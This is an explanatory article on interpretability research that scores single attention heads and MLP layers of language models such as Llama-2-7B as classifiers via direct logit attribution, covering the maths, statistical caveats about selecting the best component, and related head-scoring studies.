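# Good, bad and label-biased components inside language models

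## What is a component, and how can it make a prediction by itself?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, in which hundreds or thousands of internal parts each produce a list of numbers. The network adds these lists together, and the total determines its prediction. Because the lists are added, someone with access to the model's internals can take one part's list, pass it through the model's last step without the others, and see which answer comes out.

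In *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) systematically scored individual parts of language models, which they call components, as if each were a classifier in its own right. They used classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Good components did about as well as the full model or better. Bad components scored well below chance. Label-biased components gave the same label to every example in the test set ("biased" refers only to this fixed output, not to social prejudice). The models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-Instruct-7B and Llama-3-8B, all released in 2023 and 2024 and small and old by 2026 standards. The arithmetic behind the scores doesn't depend on the model's age.

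### A classifier made from a prompt

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

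In-context learning uses this machinery to do a task from a few examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. One such task is classifying sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. Each example goes into a template, which fixes the wording and layout. One template in Chang and colleagues' experiments puts "Review:" before the text, asks "Do you think the review is positive or negative?" on the next line, and puts the label after the question. A filled-in template with its label is called a demonstration. For example, a demonstration might contain the review "a warm and funny film", the question, and the label "positive". The prompt contains four demonstrations, two for each label in shuffled order, followed by a new review and the question with no label. The next token is the model's answer.

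That token could be anything in the vocabulary. For classification, researchers compare only the label words, here "positive" and "negative", and take the one with the higher logit. In a task with two labels, the difference between the two logits is called the margin, and its sign gives the prediction. Chang and colleagues used only single-token label words, so the answer depends on one vector at the last token of the prompt, and everything that follows concerns that position.

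### Heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another.

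Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, add vectors to the stream. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At the last token of the prompt, it computes a weight for every token so far, takes the weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens, multiplies the sum by a matrix, and adds the result to the stream at that position. A head that puts most of its weight on the word "funny" would add information about that word to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to the result, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the output to the stream.

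A component is one attention head or one MLP layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP layer, so it has 32 × 32 + 32 = 1,056 components. All four models in the study have fewer than 2,000.

### From the running total to a sum of logits

Write $x^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at the last token after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ for the output of that layer's attention heads taken together, and $m^{(l)}$ for the output of its MLP layer. Each layer adds its two outputs to what it received:

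$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Applying this from the first layer to the last, layer $L$, gives the final state as the initial token vector plus everything that any layer added:

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a^{(l)} + m^{(l)} \right)$$

The attention term still lumps all the heads of a layer together. Code for transformers usually stacks the heads' result vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ end to end and multiplies the long vector by one output matrix $W_o$, because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones. But a matrix times a stacked vector is the same as cutting the matrix into blocks, one per head, multiplying each head's vector by its own block, and adding:

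$$a^{(l)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{o_i}^{(l)} h_i^{(l)}$$

Elhage and colleagues set out this equivalence in 2021, and it is why a single head can count as a unit. Each head in a layer works in parallel with the others and adds its own vector to the stream.

Each contribution now has its own term, $z_j$. The terms are the initial vector $x^{(0)}$, then one vector for each head, then one for each MLP layer. Llama-2-7B has 1,057 terms, of which 1,056 come from heads and MLP layers and the other is $x^{(0)}$. Chang and colleagues found that the accuracy of $x^{(0)}$ was close to random on every task, and they left it out of their analysis.

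The model doesn't turn the final state straight into logits. It first normalises it, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. These models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned number:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, $\gamma$ holds the learned numbers, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. This step is not additive. Normalizing a sum generally gives a different result from summing the normalized terms, because the divisor depends on all the terms at once.

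The way round it is to run the model as usual, note the value that the root mean square takes for the full sum on this particular input, and from then on treat that value as a constant. With $\hat{\gamma} = \gamma / \text{RMS}(\sum_j z_j)$ fixed, normalisation becomes plain multiplication, and multiplication distributes over a sum. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the same move for LayerNorm, a close relative of RMSNorm: it makes the step linear without altering the computed result. What remains is the output matrix $U$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying by $U$ gives the logits:

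$$\text{logits} = \sum_j U \cdot C_j, \qquad C_j = z_j \odot \hat{\gamma}$$

The term $g_j = U \cdot C_j$ is the direct contribution of component $j$. Like the model's own output, it contains one number for every token in the vocabulary, so we can read a prediction from it in the same way. The component's prediction is the label word with the highest number, and its accuracy is the share of test examples for which that prediction is correct. Chang and colleagues used 2,000 test examples per task with equal numbers for each label, so chance is 50% with two labels and 25% with four. A component that always predicts the same label scores exactly at chance.

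The procedure involves no training, and the only matrix it uses is one the model already has. In probing, a common technique, a researcher instead trains a small classifier on a component's output. The classifier may learn part of the task during training, which makes it hard to tell how much of its accuracy comes from the component.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the residual stream has two entries and only two components write to it, $z_1 = (3, 0)$ and $z_2 = (0, 2)$. Let every entry of $\gamma$ be 1, and let the rows of $U$ be $(1, 0)$ for "positive" and $(0, 1)$ for "negative", so that the first entry counts towards "positive" and the second towards "negative".

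The full sum is $(3, 2)$. Its root mean square is $\sqrt{(9 + 4)/2} \approx 2.55$, and every vector gets divided by that same number.

| Vector | Logit for "positive" | Logit for "negative" | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 = (3, 0)$ | 1.18 | 0 | +1.18 | positive |
| $z_2 = (0, 2)$ | 0 | 0.78 | −0.78 | negative |
| $z_1 + z_2 = (3, 2)$ | 1.18 | 0.78 | +0.39 | positive |

The columns add up, apart from a rounding difference in the margin. If the review is negative, the full model gets this example wrong and $z_2$ gets it right.

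The example also shows why the divisor has to come from the full sum. If each vector were normalised by its own root mean square, both would have a logit of 1.41 for their preferred label. Adding them would then give a tie, which is not what the model computes.

Unlike logits, probabilities can't be added across components. Softmax over the two labels gives "positive" a probability of 0.76 from $z_1$ alone, 0.31 from $z_2$ alone and 0.60 from their sum. *IG-Lens* (2026) raises this objection to all additive methods and proposes a different calculation that does split a probability exactly across layers. The objection matters little for component accuracy, since a prediction depends only on which logit is highest. It would matter for a claim that a certain head supplied, say, a tenth of the model's confidence.

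### What the frozen scale costs

Chang and colleagues call their decomposition exact, and it is in the sense that the terms sum to the model's real logits. But removing a component's vector from the final sum can change a logit by a different amount than its direct contribution, because the divisor changes too. In the example, removing $z_1$ leaves a sum of $(0, 2)$ and lowers the divisor to 1.41. The logit for "negative" then rises by 0.63, from 0.78 to 1.41, although the direct contribution of $z_1$ to it was 0.

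Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this gap in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For each attention head, they compared the frozen-scale contribution to the correct token's logit with the true change, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final state and normalising again. The two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true change (95% confidence interval about 30% to 66%). They also fine-tuned a version of the model with every normalisation layer replaced by a fixed linear one, and the gap in that version was zero.

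An error of half the true size is large. It probably occurs because removing one head slightly changes the divisor, which applies to the entire logit, and the logit is large compared with what any single head adds.

The problem is smaller for classification than the figure suggests. RMSNorm divides the logits of all the labels by the same positive number, so changing that number changes the size of the margin but not its sign. The component still predicts the same label, so its accuracy is unaffected, but any claim about how *much* a head contributes needs a caveat. Baroni and colleagues' 49% figure also comes from one small model with a slightly different normalisation, so it may not hold for Llama-2-7B.

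### Where the method came from

Reading a model's internal states through its own output matrix goes back to the logit lens of 2020. The logit lens takes the whole residual stream after some middle layer, applies the model's final read-out to it, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the top tokens. On GPT-2, the lists from early layers are often nonsense, and those from later layers gradually approach the final prediction. The 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues divided layers further into heads. They studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and they set normalisation aside.

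Other researchers call the direct contribution direct logit attribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents it as a standard tool and also gives a version for margins, where a positive value means that the component promotes one token over another. Chang and colleagues moved from single predictions to computing an accuracy over a whole test set. Researchers still commonly use the underlying sum. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) starts from it and splits each head's contribution among the source tokens that the head attended to, to separate the influence of conflicting instructions in a prompt.

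*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, the results are hard to interpret, because different layers may represent the same feature in different ways. The paper's remedy is a learned translation. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024) applies the same approach to attention heads, training a separate translation, called an Attention Lens, to turn a head's output into vocabulary tokens.

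This criticism applies only partly to component accuracy. The logit lens treats a middle state as a draft of the final answer, even though later layers may completely rework that state. Measuring a head's direct contribution requires no such assumption, because the vector a head adds in layer 5 is still a term of the final sum in layer 32, and the model multiplies that sum by $U$. If later layers cancel the vector, the cancellation counts as their contribution. So $U$ is the correct matrix for finding what a head adds to the output, but it may be a poor one for finding what information the head's vector carries, since much of that information could be there for later layers to use, in a form that barely affects the logits of the label words. A learned lens is better suited to finding that information.

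### Limits of reading a component alone

A head in layer 20 depends on earlier components, because its input is the residual stream, which by then holds the output of every head and MLP layer in the 19 layers below. If the head classifies reviews with high accuracy, those earlier components may have done most of the computation, and the head may only move the result to the last position in a form that $U$ can decode. In principle, an early head could also gather information that everything later depends on, yet score 50% because it writes nothing that favours either label word.

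A component affects the output both directly, through the residual stream to the logits, and indirectly, through later components that take its output as part of their input. Component accuracy measures only the direct effect, and only at the last token. What a component does at earlier positions, such as while the model processes the demonstrations, affects the answer only through other components that attend to those positions. Experiments that remove a component during the model's computation measure the direct and indirect effects together.

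*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, considers what happens when a vector $v$ is added to the stream after some middle layer. The final state is still a sum of contributions, but it is not the old sum plus $v$, because every later layer receives a different input and its output changes non-linearly. The note also argues that the existence of a sum proves very little, since even a network without a running total can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the last layer and zero on the rest. These objections are right, and they rule out using the decomposition to forecast what happens after a change to an early component. Component accuracy is still a valid description of an unaltered run, because the decomposition splits the last layer's state, and the note accepts that the model's predictions are log-linear in the last layer.

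Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a component's contribution. A component whose margin is 0.01 in the right direction on every test example scores 100%, but removing its term from the sum would change almost no predictions. A component with a margin of 4 that points the right way on 60 examples out of 100 scores only 60%, but it can decide most of the model's answers, including many of the wrong ones. A high score therefore shows that a component's output contains the information needed for the task in a directly readable form, but it doesn't show whether the full model uses that information.

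The predictions also depend on the choice of heads and MLP layers as the units, because any sum can be split in more than one way. In the example above, $z_1 = (3, 0)$ predicts "positive". But $(3, 0)$ is also $(1, 2) + (2, -2)$, and the first of those pieces predicts "negative". If the architecture had split the vector this way, the model would have had the same outputs but one more component that predicts "negative". An MLP layer in Llama-2-7B counts as one component although it contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds its own vector.

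Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that neurons, heads and whole layers don't always correspond to single interpretable computations. They instead use an optimisation procedure to split the model's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. Only a few pieces should matter for any given input, and the rest should be removable, in any combination, without much effect on the output. In the attention layers of their test model, the procedure found pieces with specialised functions that span several heads. If that is typical, the accuracy measured for one head may reflect only part of a computation, with the other parts spread across neighbouring heads and scored separately.

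Their test model has four layers and 67 million parameters, roughly a hundredth of the size of Llama-2-7B, and finding the pieces requires a training process that takes a lot of compute and involves several design choices of its own. Heads and MLP layers are already part of the architecture, and anyone can compute their direct contributions in a single run of the model. That is a good reason to start with them, but it isn't evidence that a transformer's computations divide into heads and MLP layers.

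## How often does one component beat the full model?

In Chang and colleagues' main experiment, the most accurate component beat the full model in 22 of 32 comparisons (four models on eight tasks). Its average lead was 5.4 percentage points on the weakest model and 0.7 on the strongest. The larger average leads are too big to be luck, but much of their size comes from prompts on which the full model does badly. The smallest average lead could be a side effect of how the researchers picked the component.

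### The main experiment

For each task, Chang and colleagues drew five sets of demonstrations and put each set into three templates, which gave 15 prompts. Each prompt contained four demonstrations, except for MNLI, the only task with three labels, where each contained three. The last two demonstrations always had different labels, because language models tend to repeat the most recent label. The researchers compared the accuracy of the full model with that of its most and least accurate components on the 2,000 test examples for each task.

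The first table shows results for the weakest and strongest of the four models. All figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the 15 prompts.

| Task | Chance | Llama-2-7B: full | best | worst | Llama-3-8B: full | best | worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 50 | 75.8 | 91.7 | 12.1 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 9.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 50 | 69.2 | 69.7 | 34.1 | 79.2 | 77.4 | 22.5 |
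| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | 50 | 61.3 | 67.8 | 32.5 | 74.0 | 77.4 | 23.5 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 50 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 42.9 | 58.7 | 64.5 | 36.7 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 50 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 34.7 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 23.4 |
| MNLI (does it follow, contradict or neither?) | 33.3 | 34.4 | 46.3 | 24.1 | 59.4 | 60.7 | 10.0 |
| AGNews (topic of a news story, four labels) | 25 | 70.0 | 80.8 | 3.0 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 1.4 |
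| ARC-Easy (school science, four options) | 25 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 12.7 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 1.9 |

The averages over the eight tasks, for all four models, are:

| Model | Full model | Best component | Worst component | Lead of the best | Tasks on which the best wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.2 | 66.6 | 24.5 | 5.4 | 6 of 8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 6 of 8 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 75.0 | 76.7 | 16.7 | 1.7 | 6 of 8 |
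| Llama-3-8B | 76.3 | 77.0 | 16.0 | 0.7 | 4 of 8 |

The best component beats the full model on SST-2, QQP, WiC and MNLI for all four models, and loses to it on ARC-Easy for all four. Its largest loss is 4.3 points, on RTE with Llama-2-7B. Ten of the 22 wins are by more than 5 points, and eight of those ten are on the two Llama-2 models.

A component can beat the full model and still perform poorly. On MNLI, Llama-2-7B's best component beats the full model by 11.9 points but is wrong more than half the time.

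The worst components score far below chance. Llama-2-7B's worst component on AGNews names the right topic for 3% of the stories, when guessing would get 25%. Its worst component on SST-2 is wrong on 88% of the reviews, so reversing its answers would give higher accuracy than the full model. The worst components fall further below chance as the models improve, from an average of 17.2 points below on Llama-2-7B to 25.7 on Llama-3-8B.

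### Where the lead comes from

The best component's lead over the full model shrinks as the full model gets better. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3-8B, the full model's average accuracy rises by 15.1 points and the best component's by 10.4. The lead is the component's accuracy minus the full model's, so anything that raises only the full model's accuracy lowers it, which explains some of the decrease. The trend is also based on only four models.

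The variation between prompts is more informative. On SST-2, Llama-2-7B's accuracy has a standard deviation of 18.1 points across the 15 prompts, compared with 0.9 for the best component. Chang and colleagues report that the full model's accuracy is 50.6% under the worst of the three templates, no better than guessing. It must have averaged about 88% under the other two, since its overall mean is 75.8%. So the best component leads by about 41 points under the worst template and by only about 3 under the others.

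The same calculation for AGNews gives the full model 43.9% under the worst template and about 83% under the other two, which is higher than the best component's overall average of 80.8%. The component may do better than its own average under those two templates, so it isn't necessarily worse than the full model there, but nearly all of its 10.8-point lead has to come from the worst template.

On MNLI, by contrast, Llama-2-7B's accuracy barely varies between prompts (the standard deviation is 1.7 points) and is always close to chance. A bad template therefore can't explain why one component does better, reaching 46.3%. That component captures a little information about the task that the full model's answers hardly reflect with any of the prompts.

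### Could the lead be luck?

Chang and colleagues picked the best component using the same 2,000 examples on which they report its accuracy. They call it an "oracle" because nobody could pick it without knowing the test answers. With more than a thousand candidates, some will score above their true accuracy by luck, and the top scorer is likely to be one of them.

The size of this effect depends on the standard error, which measures how far an observed accuracy typically falls from the true one. For a component with true accuracy $p$ and $N$ test examples, it is

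$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Luck doesn't explain the best components' scores in Llama-2-7B. Random guessing between two labels on 2,000 examples gives an accuracy with a standard error of 1.1 points. If all 1,056 components guessed randomly and independently, the best would typically score roughly 54%, about 3.25 standard errors above 50%. The actual best component scores 91.7% on SST-2, which is 37 standard errors above 50%. On WiC, the best score is 57.8%, about 7 standard errors above 50%.

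But beating chance is much easier than beating the full model. Suppose a model has ten components that are each as accurate as the model, at 92%, and make mistakes independently. With a standard error of 0.6 points, the luckiest of the ten will seem to beat the model by about 0.9 points. Llama-3-8B's best component leads by the same margin on SST-2.

Averaging over tasks doesn't remove the problem, because the selection favours lucky components on every task. Llama-3-8B's best components average 77%, where the standard error is 0.9 points. At that level, picking the best of three equally accurate components with independent errors adds 0.8 points, which is more than the average lead of 0.7. Real components are tested on the same examples and share many of their errors, so it would take more than three to produce that lead, but there are over a thousand to choose from.

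All four models have fewer than 2,000 components, and the standard error on this test set never exceeds 1.1 points. Even if all the components were equally accurate and made independent errors, picking the best would add less than 4 points on average by chance. The leads of 5.4 and 4.5 points on the Llama-2 models exceed that, so at least part of each is real. The 1.7-point lead on Mistral is harder to judge. Selection alone could produce it if the model had about 18 equally accurate components with independent errors, which is possible but not obviously the case.

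A cleaner design would pick the component on half of the examples and report its accuracy on the other half. The main results don't use such a split, but Chang and colleagues did pick components on one dataset and test them on a related one. The components kept much of their lead over the full model in the Llama-2 models but lost most of it in Llama-3-8B.

Even if the best component's lead over the full model is real, the comparison is not fair. The full model gets three or four labelled examples, while picking the best component uses 2,000. The experiment can show that an accurate component exists, but finding it with only a few labels is a separate problem.

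### A model with random weights

Any network with this architecture might contain good components, even without training. Other researchers had found parts of untrained image networks that performed as well as a trained network. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the search on a copy of Llama-2-7B with random weights, using 15 prompts for each of two tasks.

| Task | Trained: full model | Trained: best component | Random: full model | Random: best component |
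|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 75.8 | 91.7 | 49.7 | 55.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 57.5 | 54.5 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

Luck could explain the best random component's score on ARC-Easy, since the best of a group of independent guessers choosing among four options would score about 28%. The 55.2% on SST-2 is slightly too high to be explained by random guessing. An untrained component still computes a fixed function of the words in the prompt, so it may respond to something superficial, such as the length of a review, that is slightly correlated with the label. That explanation is a guess, but the effect is tiny next to 91.7%, so the good components come from training.

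This control doesn't help explain the small leads on Mistral and Llama-3-8B. Those leads depend on how many trained components are nearly as accurate as the full model, and a random network has no accurate components.

### Judging a head by where it attends

Component accuracy measures a head by what it adds to the logits. Researchers can also evaluate a head by which tokens it attends to, without using the output matrix.

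At every token, an attention head computes a query vector and a key vector. To decide how much weight an earlier token gets, the head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the earlier token's key, after adjusting both for their positions in the text. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, turned this into a classifier for multiple-choice questions. For each answer option $i$ they take the key at the line break right after the option, at position $t_i$, because by that point the model has processed the whole option. They then compute

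$$S_i = q_N^\top k_{t_i}$$

where $q_N$ is the query at the last token of the prompt, and they leave out the adjustment for position. The head's answer is the option with the highest score.

The researchers used 10,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), CosmosQA (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible way to continue a text) and HaluDialogue (choosing a suitable reply in a conversation). Each question had four real options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. They picked the best head on 5% of the questions and measured its accuracy on the rest, which avoids the selection problem in the main results of Chang and colleagues.

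With no demonstrations in the prompt, the chosen head beat the full model in 28 of 32 comparisons, which cover base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the other four, all on the two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3, the head lost by less than a percentage point. Some of the head's leads were large. On HaluDialogue, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 18.9%, and one of its heads scored 68.7%.

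That 18.9% deserves some suspicion. The correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, so a model that answered "A" every time would get 25%. A model that scores well below that is probably choosing one of the two options that are never right. It has failed at the format of the test, and beating it says little about how well the head understands conversations. Demonstrations show the model the format, and for Llama-3.1-8B they remove most of the lead on three of the four benchmarks:

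| Benchmark | Full model, no demonstrations | Best head, no demonstrations | Full model, 5 demonstrations | Best head, 5 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.0 |
| CosmosQA | 80.6 | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.4 |
| HellaSwag | 38.8 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2 | 57.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 |

On HellaSwag, the head's lead over the full model falls from 24.6 points to 1.3, and on MMLU and CosmosQA the full model overtakes the head. HaluDialogue is the only benchmark where the head's lead holds, at nearly 6 points. Demonstrations also make the older Llama-2-7B much more accurate, but with five demonstrations its best head still beats the full model on three of the four benchmarks, by 6.3 to 7.7 points.

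Correcting the full model's output has a similar effect. PriDe, one of the paper's baselines, estimates how strongly a model favours each option letter and removes that preference from its answers. With no demonstrations, this brings Llama-3.1-8B to within 1.3 points of its best head on every benchmark, and above it on two. So most of that head's advantage seems to come from being less biased towards particular letters than the full model. But PriDe isn't reliable, and on Llama-2-7B without demonstrations it lowers MMLU accuracy from 26.7% to 15.5%.

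Two claims in the paper's abstract seem stronger than its results support. The abstract calls leaving out the position adjustment critical, but on Llama-3.1-8B without demonstrations, ordinary attention weights, which include the adjustment, do about as well on three benchmarks and 3.9 points worse on HellaSwag. The abstract also says that the symbols marking the options don't affect the heads, but the four best heads in Llama-2-7B became less accurate when the researchers changed the symbols. The best heads in Llama-3-8B were much steadier. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text. A few of its heads concentrate their attention on one option's symbol, to a degree that depends on the set of symbols used.

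### Finding a good head without the test labels

Choosing a head on 5% of the questions still takes 500 labelled examples. Tulchinskii and colleagues also tried a made-up task that requires no knowledge, in which the model only has to find the option that repeats a given word. They took the 5% of heads that did best on it and averaged those heads' scores on the four real benchmarks. Without demonstrations, this average beat Llama-3.1-8B by 10.3 points on HellaSwag, about 2.5 on both MMLU and CosmosQA, and 0.1 on HaluDialogue. Averaging several heads doesn't test a single component, but it does show that some of the advantage remains when the heads are chosen without labels from the benchmark.

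Their other proposal uses real questions without the answers. It ranks a head highly if the head puts a lot of attention on the options and doesn't always favour the same one. The second condition matters because some heads choose the same option for every question, usually the last, so label-biased components turn up under this way of scoring too. The top-ranked head was accurate on all four benchmarks for each of the three models they plotted, but some other high-ranking heads performed badly.

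### Do the two ways of scoring agree?

Under both scoring methods, a few heads do about as well as the full model or better, and their advantage is largest where the full model does badly. Neither study scored every head in a model both ways on the same task, so it is unknown whether the same heads do well under both methods.

The little evidence there is suggests that scoring a head by its attention can give a very different result from scoring it by its direct contribution to the logits. Chang and colleagues looked at the five heads of Llama-2-7B that were least accurate on SST-2 by direct contribution. Three of them attended more to the correct label than to the wrong one on over 70% of the test examples, while lowering the correct label's logit. Those three would count as fairly good classifiers if scored by attention.

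These findings are compatible because attention determines where a head takes information from, while what the head then writes to the residual stream depends on other matrices. So results from one method don't necessarily hold for the other. A head that attends to the right option may help the model, hurt its performance, or have very little effect on the answer.

### Training a classifier on one head

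A third approach is to train a small classifier on a head's output or attention. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, did this for questions that come with a passage containing the answer. Their classifier predicts whether a token in the passage belongs to the correct answer, using the head's attention to that token divided by the head's attention to the whole passage. Half of the examples were answer tokens, so chance is 50%.

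With the attention from a single head as input, about 5 to 10% of the heads gave an accuracy above 80%. Most of the rest fell short of that. Mistral was the exception, since the great majority of its heads did well by themselves. (The other models were versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.)

The trained classifier is unlikely to learn the task itself here, because logistic regression on a single number can learn only a cutoff and how sharply to apply it.

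Combining the ten most informative heads raised accuracy a lot, to over 95%, which matched using every head in the model. A classifier that used only the 500 heads with the lowest individual accuracy still reached about 90%. So a head that looks useless alone may carry a little information that becomes useful in combination with other heads. No ranking of single heads can show this.

Huang and colleagues built their dataset from questions that the model got wrong without the passage and right with it. The full model, given the passage, was therefore correct on every example, so no head could beat it. The experiment measures how easily the relevant information can be read from one head when the model has used the passage successfully.

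A more recent paper, *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), describes a method that improves generated text by comparing the outputs of different layers, which it chooses using attention. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, choosing layers with the three heads that disagreed most with the average of all heads gave better results than using the average. The heads don't answer questions here, so this result is at most loosely related to that of Chang and colleagues. Using half of the heads worked better than using all of them for LLaMA-7B, but using all of them worked best for Gemma-7B.

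### Larger and newer models

The largest model that Chang and colleagues tested has 13 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published component accuracies based on direct contributions for a larger model, or for any model released in 2026. Work on individual heads continues on small models. In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn a weight for each head in GPT-2 XL, two Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B, but they don't measure how accurate a head is by itself.

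For larger models, the only evidence of this kind comes from attention heads. Tulchinskii and colleagues tested 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the most recent from early 2025. Their results don't suggest that the best head's lead over the full model disappears with size. Without demonstrations, the best head of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B beat the full model on all four benchmarks, by between 5.6 and 15.9 points, while the full Llama-3-70B narrowly beat its best head on two. Small models can also beat their best head. When the prompt contained explicit instructions, Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on MMLU and CosmosQA by a little over 2 points.

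Whether one component beats the full model probably depends more on how well the model handles the prompt than on its size. If so, single components should have little or no lead over the strongest models of 2026 on tasks like SST-2, where even Llama-3-8B gets 91%. A fair test would need tasks that those models still often get wrong and access to their internals, which outside researchers don't have for the leading closed models.

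## What do the best and worst components do?

A head can classify from demonstrations by attending to the labels of the examples that most resemble the new input and raising the logits of those labels. Some of the worst heads attend in much the same way but lower those labels' logits. Researchers understand a few heads of each kind fairly well, but most of the worst heads remain unexplained.

### Copying a label from the demonstrations

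Label copying builds on the induction head, a pattern that Elhage and colleagues studied in toy models. An induction head attends to the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token and copies them to the output. If "Potter" came after "Harry" earlier in the text, the head raises the logit of "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. In the film-review template, every label comes right after a question mark and the prompt ends with one, so an induction head at the last position attends to the labels of the demonstrations.

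This isn't enough to classify a review. With two demonstrations for each label, equal attention to all four would raise "positive" and "negative" by the same amount. The head also has to give more weight to the labels of similar reviews. Let $A_+$ be its total attention to the "positive" labels in the prompt and $A_-$ its total attention to the "negative" ones. Suppose that each unit of attention to a label adds $c$ to that label's logit, and that nothing else the head attends to affects the margin. Then the head's margin is

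$$c\,(A_+ - A_-)$$

With $c = 5$, $A_+ = 0.3$ and $A_- = 0.1$, the margin is +1 and the head predicts "positive". With $c = -5$ and the same attention, it predicts "negative".

*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) traces the matching step in one head of GPT-2 Large. The prompt contained two business stories labeled "bar", a story about Liverpool's football club labeled "foo", and a new sports story. The paper translated the head's internal vectors into the words they most resembled. At the "bar" labels, the head's keys resembled words like "investor" and "profit". At the "foo" label, the key resembled "Liverpool" and "Spanish", and the query at the last token also resembled at least the words related to Liverpool. So the key at each label described the story before it, and the query matched the football story. A separate pair of matrices carried the label to the output.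 This single prompt illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

### Task-recognition and task-learning heads

A model has to work out from demonstrations which words are possible answers and which of them is right for the new input. Following earlier work, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) call these abilities task recognition and task learning. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, they look for the heads responsible for each.

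Both of their scores start from the vector $a$ that a head adds at the last token. Let $u_y$ be the row of the output matrix for label $y$, and let $P$ project a vector onto the space that the label rows span, which discards everything unrelated to the labels. For a correct label $y^*$, the scores are

$$\text{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{TL} = \frac{\text{mean over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } \; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\text{TR}}$$

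A head has a high task-recognition (TR) score if it writes strongly in the label directions, and a high task-learning (TL) score if what it writes there mostly favours the correct label. In the example below, the correct label is "positive". The first entry of each vector counts towards "positive", the second towards "negative", and the third towards neither.

| Head's output | Logit for "positive" | Logit for "negative" | TR score | TL score |
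|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 3) | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (−2, −2, 0) | −2 | −2 | 2.83 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of the TR score. It measures only length, so a head that pushes both labels down gets the same score as one that pushes both up.

Yang and colleagues scored the attention heads of six models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, for task recognition (TR) and task learning (TL). They report most of their results for Llama-3-8B. Their prompts contained eight demonstrations from seven datasets, including SST-2 and RTE. The top TR heads attended more to the labels in the demonstrations, while the top TL heads attended mostly to the new input. Induction heads overlapped much more with TR heads than with TL heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for TR, but only around the top 50% for TL. This makes sense,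 because an induction head copies whichever labels it attends to, including wrong ones.

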